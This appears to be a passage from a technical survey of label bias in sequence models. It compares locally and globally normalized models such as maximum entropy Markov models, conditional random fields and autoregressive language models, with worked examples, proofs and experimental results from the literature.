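Lafferty and colleagues adapted a small example from Bottou's thesis, in which a model has to tell the words "rib" and "rob" apart by reading one letter at a time. The model has one path for each word. The paths separate at the first letter, and after that every state has a single successor.

Lafferty and colleagues assume only that one word is slightly more common than the other. Suppose 51% of the training words are "rib" and the model now reads "rob".

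1. The letter "r" fits both words, so the model divides the mass by frequency: 0.51 for the "rib" path and 0.49 for the "rob" path.
2. The letter "o" fits only "rob". But the state on the "rib" path has one successor, which must receive a share of 1. The path keeps its 0.51, and the other path keeps its 0.49.
3. The letter "b" fits both words and changes nothing.

The path for "rib" wins by 0.51 to 0.49 whether the input is "rib" or "rob", so the model always answers "rib" and is wrong 49% of the time. More training data would not help, because 0.51 is the correct probability of "rib" given only the "r". The error occurs because the model commits to a path after the "r" and cannot use the second letter to revise it.

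A hidden Markov model with the same paths would not make this mistake, because it also assigns a probability to each observed letter. If the second state on the "rib" path produces an "o" with probability 1/32, reading an "o" there multiplies the whole path's score by 1/32.

Bottou's thesis considered two repairs that keep local normalization. One is to merge the two states after "r", so that the paths separate only at the second letter. This works here, but Lafferty and colleagues point out that such a merger is not always possible and can require an enormous number of states. The other is to allow every transition at first and let training find a good structure, but developers would then lose the benefit of building in what they already know about a task.

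### Normalizing once, over complete label sequences

The conditional random field, which Lafferty and colleagues introduced as the solution, keeps the features of the maximum entropy Markov model but drops the rule that scores sum to one at each step. Every transition gets a score $s$, which can be any number, and the model normalizes once per input:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\exp\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}s(y_{i-1},y_i,x,i)\right),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y'}\exp\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}s(y'_{i-1},y'_i,x,i)\right)$$

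The score is a weighted sum of features, $s=\sum_k\lambda_k f_k$. The partition function $Z(x)$ adds up the exponentiated scores of all possible label sequences $y'$ for the input. A transition can now raise or lower the mass of its path, which Lafferty and colleagues describe as letting some transitions "vote" more strongly than others.

In the example, suppose a matching second letter multiplies a path's score by 10 and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.1. The table compares the three models on "rob". It leaves out factors shared by both paths and, for the hidden Markov model, uses a probability of 29/32 for the right letter and 1/32 for a wrong one.

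| Model | Score of the "rib" path | Score of the "rob" path | Final probability of "rob" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy Markov model | 0.51 × 1 = 0.51 | 0.49 × 1 = 0.49 | 0.490 |
| Hidden Markov model | 0.51 × 1/32 = 0.016 | 0.49 × 29/32 = 0.444 | 0.965 |
| Conditional random field | 0.51 × 0.1 = 0.051 | 0.49 × 10 = 4.9 | 0.990 |

For the conditional random field, $Z(x)$ is 0.051 + 4.9 = 4.951, and 4.9 divided by 4.951 is 0.990.

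With only two paths the sum is trivial, but a 20-word sentence and a set of 45 tags allow about $10^{33}$ tag sequences. A program can still compute $Z(x)$ exactly because each score involves only two neighboring labels. It moves through the sentence from left to right and keeps one running total for each label at the current position. Each new total combines 45 old ones, so each word takes about 2,000 operations. *An Introduction to Conditional Random Fields* (Sutton and McCallum, 2010) notes that the partition function is intractable in general, so this efficiency depends on the simple chain of labels.

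Lafferty and colleagues also train the conditional random field by maximum likelihood, so changing the form of normalization is enough to remove label bias without replacing the training objective. The loss is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum worse than the global one.

### The first experiments

To test the explanation, Lafferty and colleagues generated noisy versions of "rib" and "rob". Each state produced its intended letter with probability 29/32 and each of the other three letters with probability 1/32. They trained both models on 2,000 samples and tested them on 500. In a typical run, the error rate was 4.6% for the conditional random field and 42% for the maximum entropy Markov model. Some errors were unavoidable because the noise sometimes turned an "i" into an "o".

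That task was designed to show label bias, so we can learn little from it about how common the problem is. A second experiment used randomly generated data with five labels and 26 possible observations. Each label depended partly on the previous two, but the models could account for only one. This mismatch is more realistic, because the grammar of real sentences also depends on words further back than a simple model considers. The conditional random field usually beat the maximum entropy Markov model, often by 10% to 20% in relative terms, and the hidden Markov model also beat the maximum entropy Markov model. The maximum entropy Markov model was ahead only on data with very low error rates, where the researchers suspect that they stopped training the conditional random field too early.

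Lafferty and colleagues then trained the models on half of the Penn Treebank, a 1.1-million-word collection of tagged English text, and tested them on the rest. The models in the first three rows of the table all use the same information about which tags go with which words and which tags follow each other. The models in the last two rows also use clues from spelling, such as capital letters, hyphens and common endings.

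| Model | Error, all words | Error, words not seen in training |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden Markov model | 5.69% | 45.99% |
| Maximum entropy Markov model | 6.37% | 54.61% |
| Conditional random field | 5.55% | 48.05% |
| Maximum entropy Markov model with spelling | 4.81% | 26.99% |
| Conditional random field with spelling | 4.27% | 23.76% |

The first three models rank as label bias would predict, but the differences are far smaller than in the artificial task. Switching from the maximum entropy Markov model to the conditional random field removed about one error in eight, while adding the spelling clues removed about one in four in either model. A developer in 2001 would have gained more from better features than from global normalization.

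Global normalization also made training slower. The maximum entropy Markov model with spelling clues needed about 100 training passes. The conditional random field took 1,000, even though it started from the Markov model's trained weights. When it started from scratch, it had still not converged after 2,000.

### A proof that local normalization loses something

The experiments do not show whether a better locally normalized model could have closed the gap. Smith and Johnson (2007), in *Weighted and Probabilistic Context-Free Grammars Are Equally Expressive*, prove that maximum entropy Markov models can represent only a strict subset of the conditional distributions that conditional random fields with the same structure can, so no such model could close the gap in every case.

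Andor, Alberti and colleagues (2016), in *Globally Normalized Transition-Based Neural Networks*, extend the result to much more powerful models. Their version allows the score of label $y_i$ to depend in any way on all earlier labels and on all of the input up to position $i$. A neural network of any size could compute this score. The only restriction is that the score cannot depend on input that comes later. Write $\mathcal P_L$ for the distributions $p(y\mid x)$ that such scores can produce with local normalization and $\mathcal P_G$ for those they can produce with global normalization. The theorem is

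$$\mathcal P_L\subsetneq\mathcal P_G$$

The set $\mathcal P_G$ includes every locally normalized model. If a global model uses the logarithms of a local model's probabilities as its scores, the exponentiated scores of all label sequences add up to one, so $Z(x)=1$ and the two models define the same distribution.

For the other half of the proof, it is enough to find one task that a global model can solve and no local model can. Smith and Johnson credit Michael Collins with pointing out that such examples exist. In the version by Andor and colleagues, the data contain only two tagged sentences:

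- The input "a b c" has the tags A B C.
- The input "a b e" has the tags A D E.

The middle symbol "b" is ambiguous until the third symbol arrives. A local model has to divide the mass between B and D when it has read only "a b", which is the same in both sentences. The probability of a complete tag sequence is a product of three factors, so it cannot exceed its second factor. This gives

$$p_L(\text{A B C}\mid\text{a b c})+p_L(\text{A D E}\mid\text{a b e})\le p_L(\text{B}\mid\text{A},\text{a b})+p_L(\text{D}\mid\text{A},\text{a b})\le 1$$

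A perfect tagger would give each of the two correct answers a probability of 1, for a sum of 2. For a local model, the sum is at most 1, no matter how it computes its scores or how long it trains.

A global model needs only one parameter, $\alpha$, to do better. A tag sequence scores $\alpha$ for each pair of neighboring tags that occurs in the data and $\alpha$ for each match between a symbol and its tag. For the input "a b e", the sequence A D E has two known tag pairs and three matches, so it scores $5\alpha$. The sequence A B C has two known pairs but only two matches, because "e" never has the tag C, so it scores $4\alpha$. No other sequence scores more than $4\alpha$.

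With five possible tags, there are 125 three-tag sequences. If $\alpha=5$, the correct sequence has probability 0.986 for "a b e" and also for "a b c". These probabilities add up to 1.97, which no local model can match, and both approach 1 as $\alpha$ grows. The global model reads its input in the same order as the local one and also has no access to "e" when it scores the second tag. But once it reads "e", all paths through B get low scores, and the model doesn't have to preserve the probability mass they had earlier.

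The inequality limits the probability of the correct answers, but a local model can sometimes still rank the right one first. Suppose "a b c" makes up 51% of the data, so that B gets 0.51 and D gets 0.49. When the third symbol is "e", the paths through B still have a total probability of 0.51. The model gives the wrong answer if it puts all of that on one third tag, but if it splits the 0.51 so that each path through B gets less than 0.49, A D E ranks first with 0.49. The rib/rob model cannot split probability this way because its states have only one successor.

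### Why looking ahead by a fixed distance fails

A model that reads one symbol ahead before choosing each tag avoids the problem in this example, because it reads "c" or "e" before choosing between B and D. The problem returns when the distinguishing symbol comes one position later. For the inputs "a b b c" and "a b b e", with the tags A B B C and A D D E, the model has read only "a b b" when it chooses the second tag, so the inequality applies again.

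The same construction works for any fixed distance. If the model sees $k$ symbols ahead and the input has $k+1$ copies of "b", the model must choose the first label before it sees the last symbol. Smith and Johnson prove the corresponding result for maximum entropy Markov models and add that looking back at earlier symbols does not help. A local model can represent every distribution only if it sees the entire input before it chooses the first label.

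In practice, a little lookahead can still help a lot, because the deciding evidence is often nearby. Andor and colleagues report that without lookahead, their locally normalized parser (a program that analyzes sentence structure) lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy, while their globally normalized parser lost very little.

The theorem also does not apply to every model whose probabilities sum to one at each step. Smith and Johnson show that hidden Markov models that draw the next label and word together can represent exactly the same conditional distributions as conditional random fields with equivalent features. A hidden Markov model is locally normalized too, but its probabilities cover the words as well as the labels, so an unlikely word lowers the path's score. The limitation arises when a model normalizes over labels alone and treats each word as given. Smith and Johnson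 attribute it to this conditional structure, not to the training method.

### Other causes of the same errors

In *Conditional Structure versus Conditional Estimation in NLP Models* (2002), Klein and Manning examined the mistakes of a maximum entropy Markov model on the Penn Treebank. They first separated the effects of changing the training objective and changing the model structure, which researchers had often done together. When they kept the hidden Markov model but trained it to predict tags from words, which makes it equivalent to a simple conditional random field, accuracy rose from 91.23% to 91.44%. Switching to the structure of the maximum entropy Markov model lowered accuracy to 89.22%, but label bias in the loose sense did not seem to be the reason.

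If states with few likely successors receive too much probability, a tagger should predict those tags too often. For each tag, Klein and Manning compared how often a model wrongly predicted that tag with how predictable the next tag was. They found no clear relationship for the maximum entropy Markov model, and any slight trend went in the opposite direction.

They found a different pattern, which they call observation bias. It appears in the sentence "All the indexes dove." Here "All" is a predeterminer, the tag for a word that comes before a determiner such as "the". In the training data, "All" is a determiner in 106 of 135 cases and a predeterminer in only 26. Two determiners in a row are rare, so a hidden Markov model still tags "All" correctly. The maximum entropy Markov model gets it wrong, giving the wrong tagging a probability of about 0.74 and the correct one about 0.27.

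This happens because "the" has only one possible tag in this slightly simplified example. The model gives that tag a probability of 1 whatever the previous tag was, so the unlikely pair of determiners in "All the" doesn't lower the probability of the sequence. This is the reverse of the "rib" and "rob" example, where the previous state determines the next step and the observation has no effect.

To test how much this matters, Klein and Manning made the model disregard words that have only one possible tag. The model kept the tag at that position but averaged over all the words that could have stood there, so the fit between neighboring tags affected the result again. The error rate fell from 10.8% to 9.5% overall, and from 17.1% to 15.0% for words directly before a single-tag word. This closed about half of the gap to the hidden Markov model. Klein and Manning expect the effect to be far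 weaker in taggers that also use the next word, as better taggers of the time could.

Whether Klein and Manning's finding counts against label bias depends on the definition. They use the term for a bias toward states with predictable successors, and their measurements suggest that this is not the main cause. But the mistake in "All the" is label bias in the strict sense, because the word "the" is evidence against the tag chosen for "All", and the model cannot lower the score of that earlier choice. They trace both effects to the same assumption, that a label does not depend on later observations.

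A more severe failure suggests another cause. In *Stacked Sequential Learning*, Cohen and Carvalho (2005) trained several models to predict whether each line of an email belonged to the signature at the end. The data contained 33,013 lines from 617 messages, and about 10% of the lines belonged to signatures.

| Model | Error rate | Error rate after training with swapped lines |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that labels each line separately | 3.47% | unaffected by the swaps |
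| Maximum entropy Markov model | 31.83% | 2.18% |
| Conditional random field | 1.17% | 1.85% |

The maximum entropy Markov model did far worse than a classifier that ignored the order of the lines. It often mistook one line in the middle of a message for part of a signature and then labeled every later line the same way. Cohen and Carvalho argue that label bias does not explain why it did worse. Label bias limits what the model can represent, but the model can still represent everything the classifier can by ignoring the previous label.

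Cohen and Carvalho attribute the tagger's errors to a mismatch between training and use, which is a form of exposure bias. In the training data, a signature line is always followed by more signature lines, so the model learned to rely heavily on the previous label. When they weakened this regularity by randomly swapping lines within the training messages, each with 10% probability, the error rate fell to 2.18%.

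The evidence for this explanation is good but does not rule out label bias. Before the swaps, the signature label had only one possible successor, like the states in the "rib" path, and later lines of ordinary text could not lower the score of a false start. The swaps gave the label a second successor, so they reduced both the reliance on a possibly wrong label and the conditions for label bias.

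## Whether label bias survives when the model reads the whole input

Translation systems read the whole source sentence, and chatbots the whole prompt, before writing their first word. The proof that local normalization makes a model less expressive does not cover such models, because its counterexample requires two inputs that the tagger cannot yet tell apart when it has to choose between their tags.

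No other counterexample can replace this one, because the chain rule holds for every distribution. Take any distribution over outputs $y$ for an input $x$, including that of a globally normalized model. The probability of a prefix is the total probability of all outputs that start with it, and dividing the probabilities of neighboring prefixes gives the next-token probabilities:

$$p(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})=\frac{p(y_1,\dots,y_t\mid x)}{p(y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}\mid x)}$$

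Each numerator cancels the next denominator in the product of these fractions, which leaves $p(y\mid x)$. A local model that conditions on the whole input and all its earlier output can therefore represent every distribution a global model can. Label bias in the strict sense disappears, because the whole input is available before the first choice. But the chain rule does not guarantee that training finds the right fractions, or that a network of realistic size can compute them.

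### From whole-sequence scores to next-token scores

*Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact method for turning a global, energy-based model into a local, autoregressive one. An autoregressive model, such as an ordinary language model, predicts each token from the tokens before it. An energy-based model, like a conditional random field, gives each whole sequence one score $R(x,y)$, exponentiates it and divides by the partition function $Z(x)$.

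Let $s_t$ stand for the input together with the first $t-1$ output tokens. The score of a sequence is a sum of step scores, $R(x,y)=\sum_t r(s_t,y_t)$. If it has no natural split, the last step can carry all of it. Using the step scores directly as logits would usually produce a different distribution. The correct logits are

$$q(s_t,y_t)=r(s_t,y_t)+V(s_{t+1}),\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_{v}\exp q(s,v)$$

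The sum runs over all possible next tokens $v$. $V$ is a function, not the vocabulary, and it is zero once the sequence has ended. Working backward from the end shows that $V(s)$ is the logarithm of the summed exponentiated scores of all continuations of $s$. A token's logit is therefore its own score plus the value of everything that could follow it.

A short calculation confirms that the two models agree. The softmax subtracts $V(s_t)$ from each logit, so the log-probability of a whole output is

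$$\sum_t\big[q(s_t,y_t)-V(s_t)\big]=\sum_t\big[r(s_t,y_t)+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)\big]=R(x,y)-V(x)$$

All the intermediate values cancel. $V(x)$ covers every complete output, so it equals $\log Z(x)$, and both models give each output the same probability.

Converting local scores to global scores takes much less computation than the reverse. A program converts local scores to global ones by subtracting $V$ at each step, so the number of operations grows in proportion to the length. The reverse conversion requires summing over all continuations, so the number of operations grows exponentially with the length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 20 steps, the first conversion takes about a million operations and the second about $10^{94}$.

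Smith and Johnson describe an older conversion of the same kind, which Zhiyi Chi published in 1999 for weighted grammars. Chi multiplies the weight of each grammar rule by the total weight of all the derivations that can follow it, then divides by the total weight of all derivations from the symbol that the rule expands. In logarithms, this is again the step score plus the value of what follows, minus the normalizer.

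The recipe requires the total weight to be finite. If a grammar lets the symbol A become either "A A" or "a", each with weight 1, the weights of its infinitely many trees add up to infinity. Smith and Johnson fix this by dividing each rule's weight by a large constant for every word it produces. The weights of all trees for the same sentence shrink by the same factor, so their relative probabilities stay the same while the total becomes finite. Blondel and colleagues avoid the problem by setting a maximum length.

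### Three sequences with the same score

Suppose a global model allows only three sequences, "a c", "b d" and "b e", and gives each a score of 0, so each has a probability of 1/3. All step scores $r$ are also 0.

The token "a" has one continuation, so $V=\log 1=0$, and "b" has two, so $V=\log 2\approx 0.693$. The correct logits for the first token are therefore 0 for "a" and 0.693 for "b", which the softmax turns into probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. A local model that left out $V$ would give both tokens a logit of 0 and a probability of 1/2.

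| Sequence | Global model | Local model with $V$ | Local model without $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a c | 1/3 | 1/3 × 1 = 1/3 | 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 |
| b d | 1/3 | 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 | 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 |
| b e | 1/3 | 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 | 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 |

The last column shows label bias in the loose sense, because the path with a single continuation gets twice the probability of each of the others without justification. The model in the third column also normalizes at every step but does not have this bias. The error in the last column is the probability of the prefix "b", which is 1/2 but should be 2/3.

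Maximum-likelihood training corrects this mistake without computing $V$ explicitly. If the three sequences are equally common in the data, two thirds of the reference sequences start with "b", and teacher forcing trains the model to give "b" that probability at the first step. The cross-entropy is 1.099 nats for the correct model and 1.155 for the model that makes the mistake, so minimizing cross-entropy favors the correct model.

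### How far the equivalence carries over to real networks

Blondel and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If the scores can be any function, as if a table stored a separate number for every context and token, maximum-likelihood training has the same minimum loss for local and global models and leads to the same distribution. At that minimum, the loss accounts for all continuations. Blondel and colleagues use this result to dispute Bachmann and Nagarajan's earlier argument that teacher forcing is too short-sighted to teach a model to plan. They conclude that if a trained model fails to plan, the cause is the difficulty of reaching the minimum.

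The experiments support the theorem on a very small scale. They used artificial languages with few enough tokens and short enough sequences to compute the partition function exactly. The local model was a Transformer that sees only earlier tokens, and the energy-based model was a Transformer that sees the whole sequence at once. Both reached the same minimum loss, and their loss curves stayed close throughout training. The experiments don't show what happens with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, where nobody can compute the partition function.

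Real networks only approximate the correct logits $q^*$. For outputs of at most $T$ tokens, Blondel and colleagues bound the resulting error by

$$\mathrm{KL}\le 2T\max_{s,v}\,|q^*(s,v)-q(s,v)|$$

The bound applies to both the forward and the reverse KL divergence. If every logit is within 0.01 of its correct value, the divergence is at most 2 nats for 100 tokens and 20 nats for 1,000. The bound grows with length, but the actual divergence can be far smaller. In the three-sequence example, the model without $V$ has one logit that is off by 0.693. If the end marker counts as a third step, the bound is 4.2 nats, while the actual divergence is about 0.06.

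Blondel and colleagues also cite a theorem that some Transformer can approximate $q^*$ arbitrarily closely, provided that its internal vectors grow with the vocabulary. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find such a network. They point out that $q$ has a "dual task" because it must represent the score of the current token and also summarize all possible futures, using only what came before. The energy-based model only has to score a finished sequence. They leave open how much harder the dual task is to learn.

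### Taggers and translators with and without the full input

Goyal, Dyer and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2019), in *An Empirical Investigation of Global and Local Normalization*, ran the most direct test. Their first task was supertagging, in which a program gives each word one of 1,284 detailed grammatical categories. They built a recurrent network in which an encoder turns the sentence into one vector per word. Of these vectors, the decoder can use only the one for the word it is tagging. If the encoder reads from left to right, that vector contains no information about later words, so the strict-subset theorem applies. The theorem no longer applies if the encoder reads in both directions, because every vector can then reflect the whole sentence.

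The second task was German-to-English translation, where the decoder always had access to the full source sentence. Translation has far more possible outputs than tagging because the vocabulary has 32,000 entries and the output has no fixed length.

Goyal and colleagues could not train the global models by exact maximum likelihood because the partition function required too much computation. Instead, they ran beam search during training and adjusted the models to reduce errors in the output. Beam search makes abrupt choices that give no usable gradient, so they replaced these choices with a smooth approximation. They trained local models in the same way, which makes the comparison fair because both kinds of model learned from their own search results and only the normalization differed.

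This training needs a good starting point, and an ordinary pretrained model is a poor one for global normalization because its raw scores are meaningful only after the softmax. When Goyal and colleagues decoded an ordinary translation model with its raw scores, BLEU fell from 27.62 to 4.30. They therefore also pretrained "self-normalized" models, with a penalty that pushes the logarithm of the normalizer toward zero at every step. In translation, the penalty lowered the average log normalizer from 24.7 to 0.65, so raw scores nearly equaled log-probabilities, although the models were slightly worse.

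The table gives accuracy in percent for tagging and BLEU for translation. "Pretrained" refers to the starting model with beam search.

| Task | Starting point | Pretrained | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging, left to right | ordinary | 77.76 | 83.90 | 83.93 |
| Tagging, left to right | self-normalized | 73.83 | 83.35 | 85.50 |
| Tagging, both directions | ordinary | 93.29 | 93.76 | 93.73 |
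| Tagging, both directions | self-normalized | 91.94 | 92.78 | 92.63 |
| Translation | ordinary | 27.62 | 29.28 | 26.24 |
| Translation | self-normalized | 26.63 | 27.71 | 29.27 |

The results for the best local and best global models fit the theory well. With partial input, the global model leads by 1.6 points, 85.50 to 83.90. With full input, the scores are nearly equal, at 93.76 to 93.73 in tagging and 29.28 to 29.27 in translation.

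In the left-to-right tagger, global normalization adds 2.15 points from the self-normalized start but only 0.03 from the ordinary start. The ordinary start probably held the global model back, since the raw scores it provided were unsuitable. Goyal and colleagues ran each configuration at least three times and reported the run that did best on development data. They don't report the spread across runs, so a difference of 0.15 points in either direction means little.

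Reading the whole sentence helped much more than changing the normalization, raising the accuracy of the ordinary pretrained tagger from 77.76% to 93.29%. Label bias can explain only part of this gain, because later words also help identify the current word's tag. The globally normalized left-to-right tagger has no label bias in the strict sense, but it reached only 85.50%.

### A bias that comes from searching during training

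Goyal and colleagues emphasize a different comparison, in translation, where the global model scored 1.56 BLEU points higher than the local one. Both models started from the same self-normalized network and could read the full source sentence. Label bias, in either the strict or the loose sense, doesn't explain the gap, because the two models can represent the same distributions. Goyal and colleagues suggest a second source of bias, which arises when beam search misses good outputs during training.

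Suppose beam search keeps two partial translations, a wrong one and a right one, each with a probability of 0.2. A local model has to pass on the full 0.2 in both cases:

- If it divides the wrong one's share 60/30/10, the extended translations have probabilities of 0.12, 0.06 and 0.02.
- If it divides the right one's share 50/40/10, they have 0.10, 0.08 and 0.02.

Beam search keeps the top two, 0.12 and 0.10, so the wrong translation stays in the beam. If the reference continues with the option at 0.08, the search drops it. A global model could learn to give every extension of the wrong translation a score near zero, which would free both places for extensions of the right translation.

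A local model could also avoid this by spreading the 0.2 thinly over thousands of next words or, since it has read the whole source sentence, by giving the wrong translation a lower probability at an earlier step. So the argument is about how easily training finds a solution. Goyal and colleagues say that this bias would disappear with exact search.

The evidence for this second bias is weaker than for the first. The local model that started from the ordinary network matched the best global model, so whatever bias exists did not stop local training from reaching the same score. Goyal and colleagues expect that a better starting point would improve global models further, but they did not have one to test.

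The global model's BLEU gain from the self-normalized start comes mostly from producing longer translations. On development data, its translations were 95.9% as long as the references, compared with 91.8% for the local model. It matched more three-word and four-word sequences but slightly fewer single words and word pairs. Under the BLEU formula, these figures imply that about 1.3 of the 1.6 points come from a smaller penalty for short output. The advantage was 0.9 points for source sentences of up to 20 words and between 1.1 and 1.4 points for longer ones.

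### Models that have no input at all

A language model that simply continues text has no separate input, so no later evidence can arrive from outside. Ou (2022), in *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing*, argues that label bias affects such models as well. The argument rests on an example with three training sentences, the last of which contains a mistake:

- Tom likes tea
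- John likes tea
- Alice like tea

Ou fits a local bigram model, which predicts each word from the previous word alone, and gives every unseen word pair the same small probability $\epsilon$. The model assigns the new sentences "Alice likes tea" and "Tom like tea" the same probability, 1/3 × $\epsilon$ × 1 × 1. The correct sentence should be more probable, because "likes" is twice as common as "like" in the data. Ou attributes the tie to local normalization, which makes the model pass all the probability on to "tea" after the wrong word "like", just as it does after "likes".

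An energy-based model with features for the same word pairs assigns the correct sentence, "Alice likes tea", about twice the probability of "Tom like tea" (log-probabilities of −7.06 and −7.79).

The two models in the example differ because of the smoothing, which treats all unseen pairs alike, and not because of a limit of local normalization. Smith and Johnson's conversion applies to simple chains like this one, so some local bigram model has exactly the same probabilities as Ou's global model. If unseen pairs ending in "likes" got $2\epsilon$ and those ending in "like" got $\epsilon$, in line with the frequencies of the two words, the local model would also make the correct sentence twice as probable.

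The global model's finite scores also don't maximize the likelihood of the training data. With the features Ou chose, that likelihood is highest when both new sentences have a probability of zero, so the scores must come from training that stopped before it reached this limit, or from some other restraint on the parameters. Ou says that the harm from label bias depends on the data and the model, and that the question needs more theoretical work. The example still illustrates that two kinds of model with the same expressive power can generalize differently from the same few sentences.

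### When the value of the future is too hard to compute

Even with perfect training, $V$ can be too hard for any practical network to compute. *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) constructs texts for which this is true. Each text is a logical formula followed by an assignment of true and false (1 and 0) that satisfies it. An energy-based model can score such a text quickly, because checking a given assignment is easy. But a local model must predict the first bit of the assignment from the formula alone, which requires finding out which solutions exist.

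The proof makes this precise by adding a switch to an arbitrary formula $F$.

1. If the switch is 0, all other variables must also be 0. This gives exactly one solution.
2. If the switch is 1, the other variables must satisfy $F$. This gives $k$ solutions, where $k$ is unknown.
3. All solutions of the new formula are equally probable, so the switch is 1 with probability $k/(k+1)$.

This probability is 0 if $F$ has no solution and 1/2 if it has one solution. A model that computed the probability correctly and quickly for every formula would solve the satisfiability problem. As in the three-sequence example, where the model had to count one continuation after "a" and two after "b", the model has to count continuations, but here no fast way of counting them is known.

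Even a very rough estimate of the probability must be hard to compute. Lin and colleagues add free variables to the second case, each of which doubles its number of solutions. With ten free variables, the switch is 0 with probability 1 if $F$ has no solution, and at most 1/1,025 if it has any. A rough estimate could tell these probabilities apart, and so reveal whether $F$ has a solution. A local model will also rank some texts wrongly, giving an impossible text at least as much probability as a possible one.

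The result assumes, as most computer scientists believe, that no family of programs of moderate size can solve satisfiability. Under that assumption, either the model's running time or its number of parameters must grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the text. More training data would not help, because the theorem covers all possible parameter values.

Access to the full input does not remove this limit. Lin and colleagues note that their proof also covers models that receive the formula as input and only have to produce the assignment. Such a model fails because it does too little computation per token, whereas the left-to-right tagger failed because it lacked information.

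It is uncertain how much this matters for ordinary text. The theorem concerns the hardest formulas and ever longer texts, and a large enough lookup table would solve the problem for any fixed length. Lin and colleagues do not know whether most easily checkable languages cause the same difficulty. They do mention more natural cases, such as text written to be logically coherent or to express a given meaning.

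*Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) proves a newer result about average performance. Like much of cryptography, it assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Under this assumption, some distributions are easy to sample from, yet every efficient autoregressive model has an excess loss on them that grows at least in proportion to output length.

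For example, suppose each text is produced by a program that expands a secret key of 100 random bits into 1,000 random-looking bits and then prints the key at the end. The text contains only 100 bits of real uncertainty, but a fast model that reads from left to right cannot distinguish the first 1,000 bits from coin tosses, so its loss is about one bit on each of them. If the key came first, the same model could predict everything after it. The chain rule holds for both orders, but the order determines whether local prediction is easy.

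Mazor and colleagues also show that an efficient local model is equivalent, to within 2 bits, to a compression program whose codes sort in the same order as the original texts. Texts that share a prefix therefore occupy one unbroken stretch of the sorted list, and the length of that stretch gives the prefix probability. A general compression program doesn't have to preserve this order, so in the example it could store just the key.

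A related difficulty arises when a user adds a condition to a model that already works well, such as requiring a certain word near the end of the output. The correct next-token probabilities then depend on how likely each continuation is to meet the condition, which is a new $V$ that the model never learned. Pachet and Roy point out that computing these probabilities exactly can be hard even if the original ones are easy to compute.

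Lin and colleagues list three ways to escape the limit, each with a drawback. Energy-based models can't be sampled quickly, and lookup models don't have a compact set of parameters. Models with hidden intermediate steps can't score text quickly, because the probability of a text is a sum over all the hidden steps that could have led to it. For instance, a generator could first pick a hidden assignment and then write a formula that the assignment satisfies. Each step would be easy, and the visible formulas would be exactly those that have a solution. The hidden steps must come before the visible text, since adding them afterward doesn't make the model more powerful.

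Lin and colleagues tried the first of these options in pilot experiments. Their energy-based models, built from recurrent networks and Transformers, had worse perplexity than comparable local models. The researchers could not tell whether this was due to the architecture or to the training method they had to use in place of maximum likelihood.

Hidden steps resemble the reasoning that current language models write before they answer. *Beyond Autoregression*, a 2024 paper on text diffusion models, cites several studies showing that such steps extend what autoregressive Transformers can express by allowing more computation before each visible token. But a model that reads a formula and then reasons for a number of steps polynomial in the formula's length still does only polynomial work, so under the assumption of Lin and colleagues it cannot solve every formula either.

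## Label bias as an explanation of generic and short text

A model that reads the whole input has no label bias in the strict sense, but some researchers still blame label bias for generic replies and for translations that stop too soon. For generic replies, they mean label bias in the loose sense, a preference for paths with few plausible continuations. Wang, Liu and Liu (2020) made the fullest case for this explanation of generic replies in *Investigating Label Bias in Beam Search for Open-ended Text Generation*.

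### The argument from few continuations

If $n$ next tokens are equally plausible, local normalization gives each a probability of $1/n$. After "thank", almost the only plausible word is "you", so "thank you" keeps nearly all the probability of "thank". After "Mr", the probability splits among many names. Suppose "thank" and "Mr" each start 2% of all replies, and 100 names are equally likely to follow "Mr". Then "thank you" has a probability of about 2%, while "Mr" followed by any particular name has a probability of 0.02%.

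Specific text contains names, numbers and other words that are hard to predict, so its path goes through many more such splits than a stock phrase does. Each split lowers the path's probability, and later words cannot raise it again because no next-token probability exceeds 1. Beam search keeps the most probable paths, so it ends up with stock phrases. Any high-entropy next-token distribution has the same effect, even if the tokens are not equally plausible.

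*A Globally Normalized Neural Model for Semantic Parsing* (2021) applies the same argument to programs that turn sentences into formal code, where the number of allowed actions differs from step to step.

Wang and colleagues looked for the effect in dialogue. They pretrained a Transformer on more than 10 million turns from Reddit, then trained it on 123,000 turns from ConvAI2, a cleaner dialogue collection. They decoded with a beam width of 6, ranking outputs by average log-probability per token. They then measured the perplexity of the replies using a small GPT-2 model without access to the conversations. The beam search replies clustered at low perplexity, while the human replies were spread out, with a long tail at high perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of plausible next tokens, so Wang and colleagues read the cluster as a symptom of label bias.

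Their own dialogue model also gave the beam search replies far lower perplexity than the human ones. They concluded that the dull replies come mostly from errors in the model, which a better search would not fix.

### Ranking the true reply against stock sentences

To measure label bias directly, Wang and colleagues picked the 50 sentences from the ConvAI2 training data that had the lowest perplexity under GPT-2, such as "What do you do for a living?" For each test conversation, the dialogue model scored these 50 sentences and the true human reply. The researchers had picked the sentences without looking at the conversations, so they expected a good model to rank the true reply first.

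The true reply ranked 44.7th out of 51 on average. A random order would put it 26th on average (the paper gives 25.5), so the model did much worse than chance.

### A loss that compares whole replies

Their remedy adds a second loss to the usual token loss. It gives each reply a score, the average of its logits before the softmax:

$$s(x,y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}u_{y_t}$$

Wang and colleagues replaced the partition function, which they could not compute, with a sum over a handful of candidates:

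1. Beam search produces a set $H$ of six replies to the input.
2. The model scores these six and the human reply $y$.
3. A softmax turns the seven scores into shares, and the sequence loss is the negative logarithm of the human reply's share.

$$L_{\text{seq}}=-\log\frac{\exp s(x,y)}{\sum_{y'\in\{y\}\cup H}\exp s(x,y')},\qquad L=L_{\text{token}}+5\,L_{\text{seq}}$$

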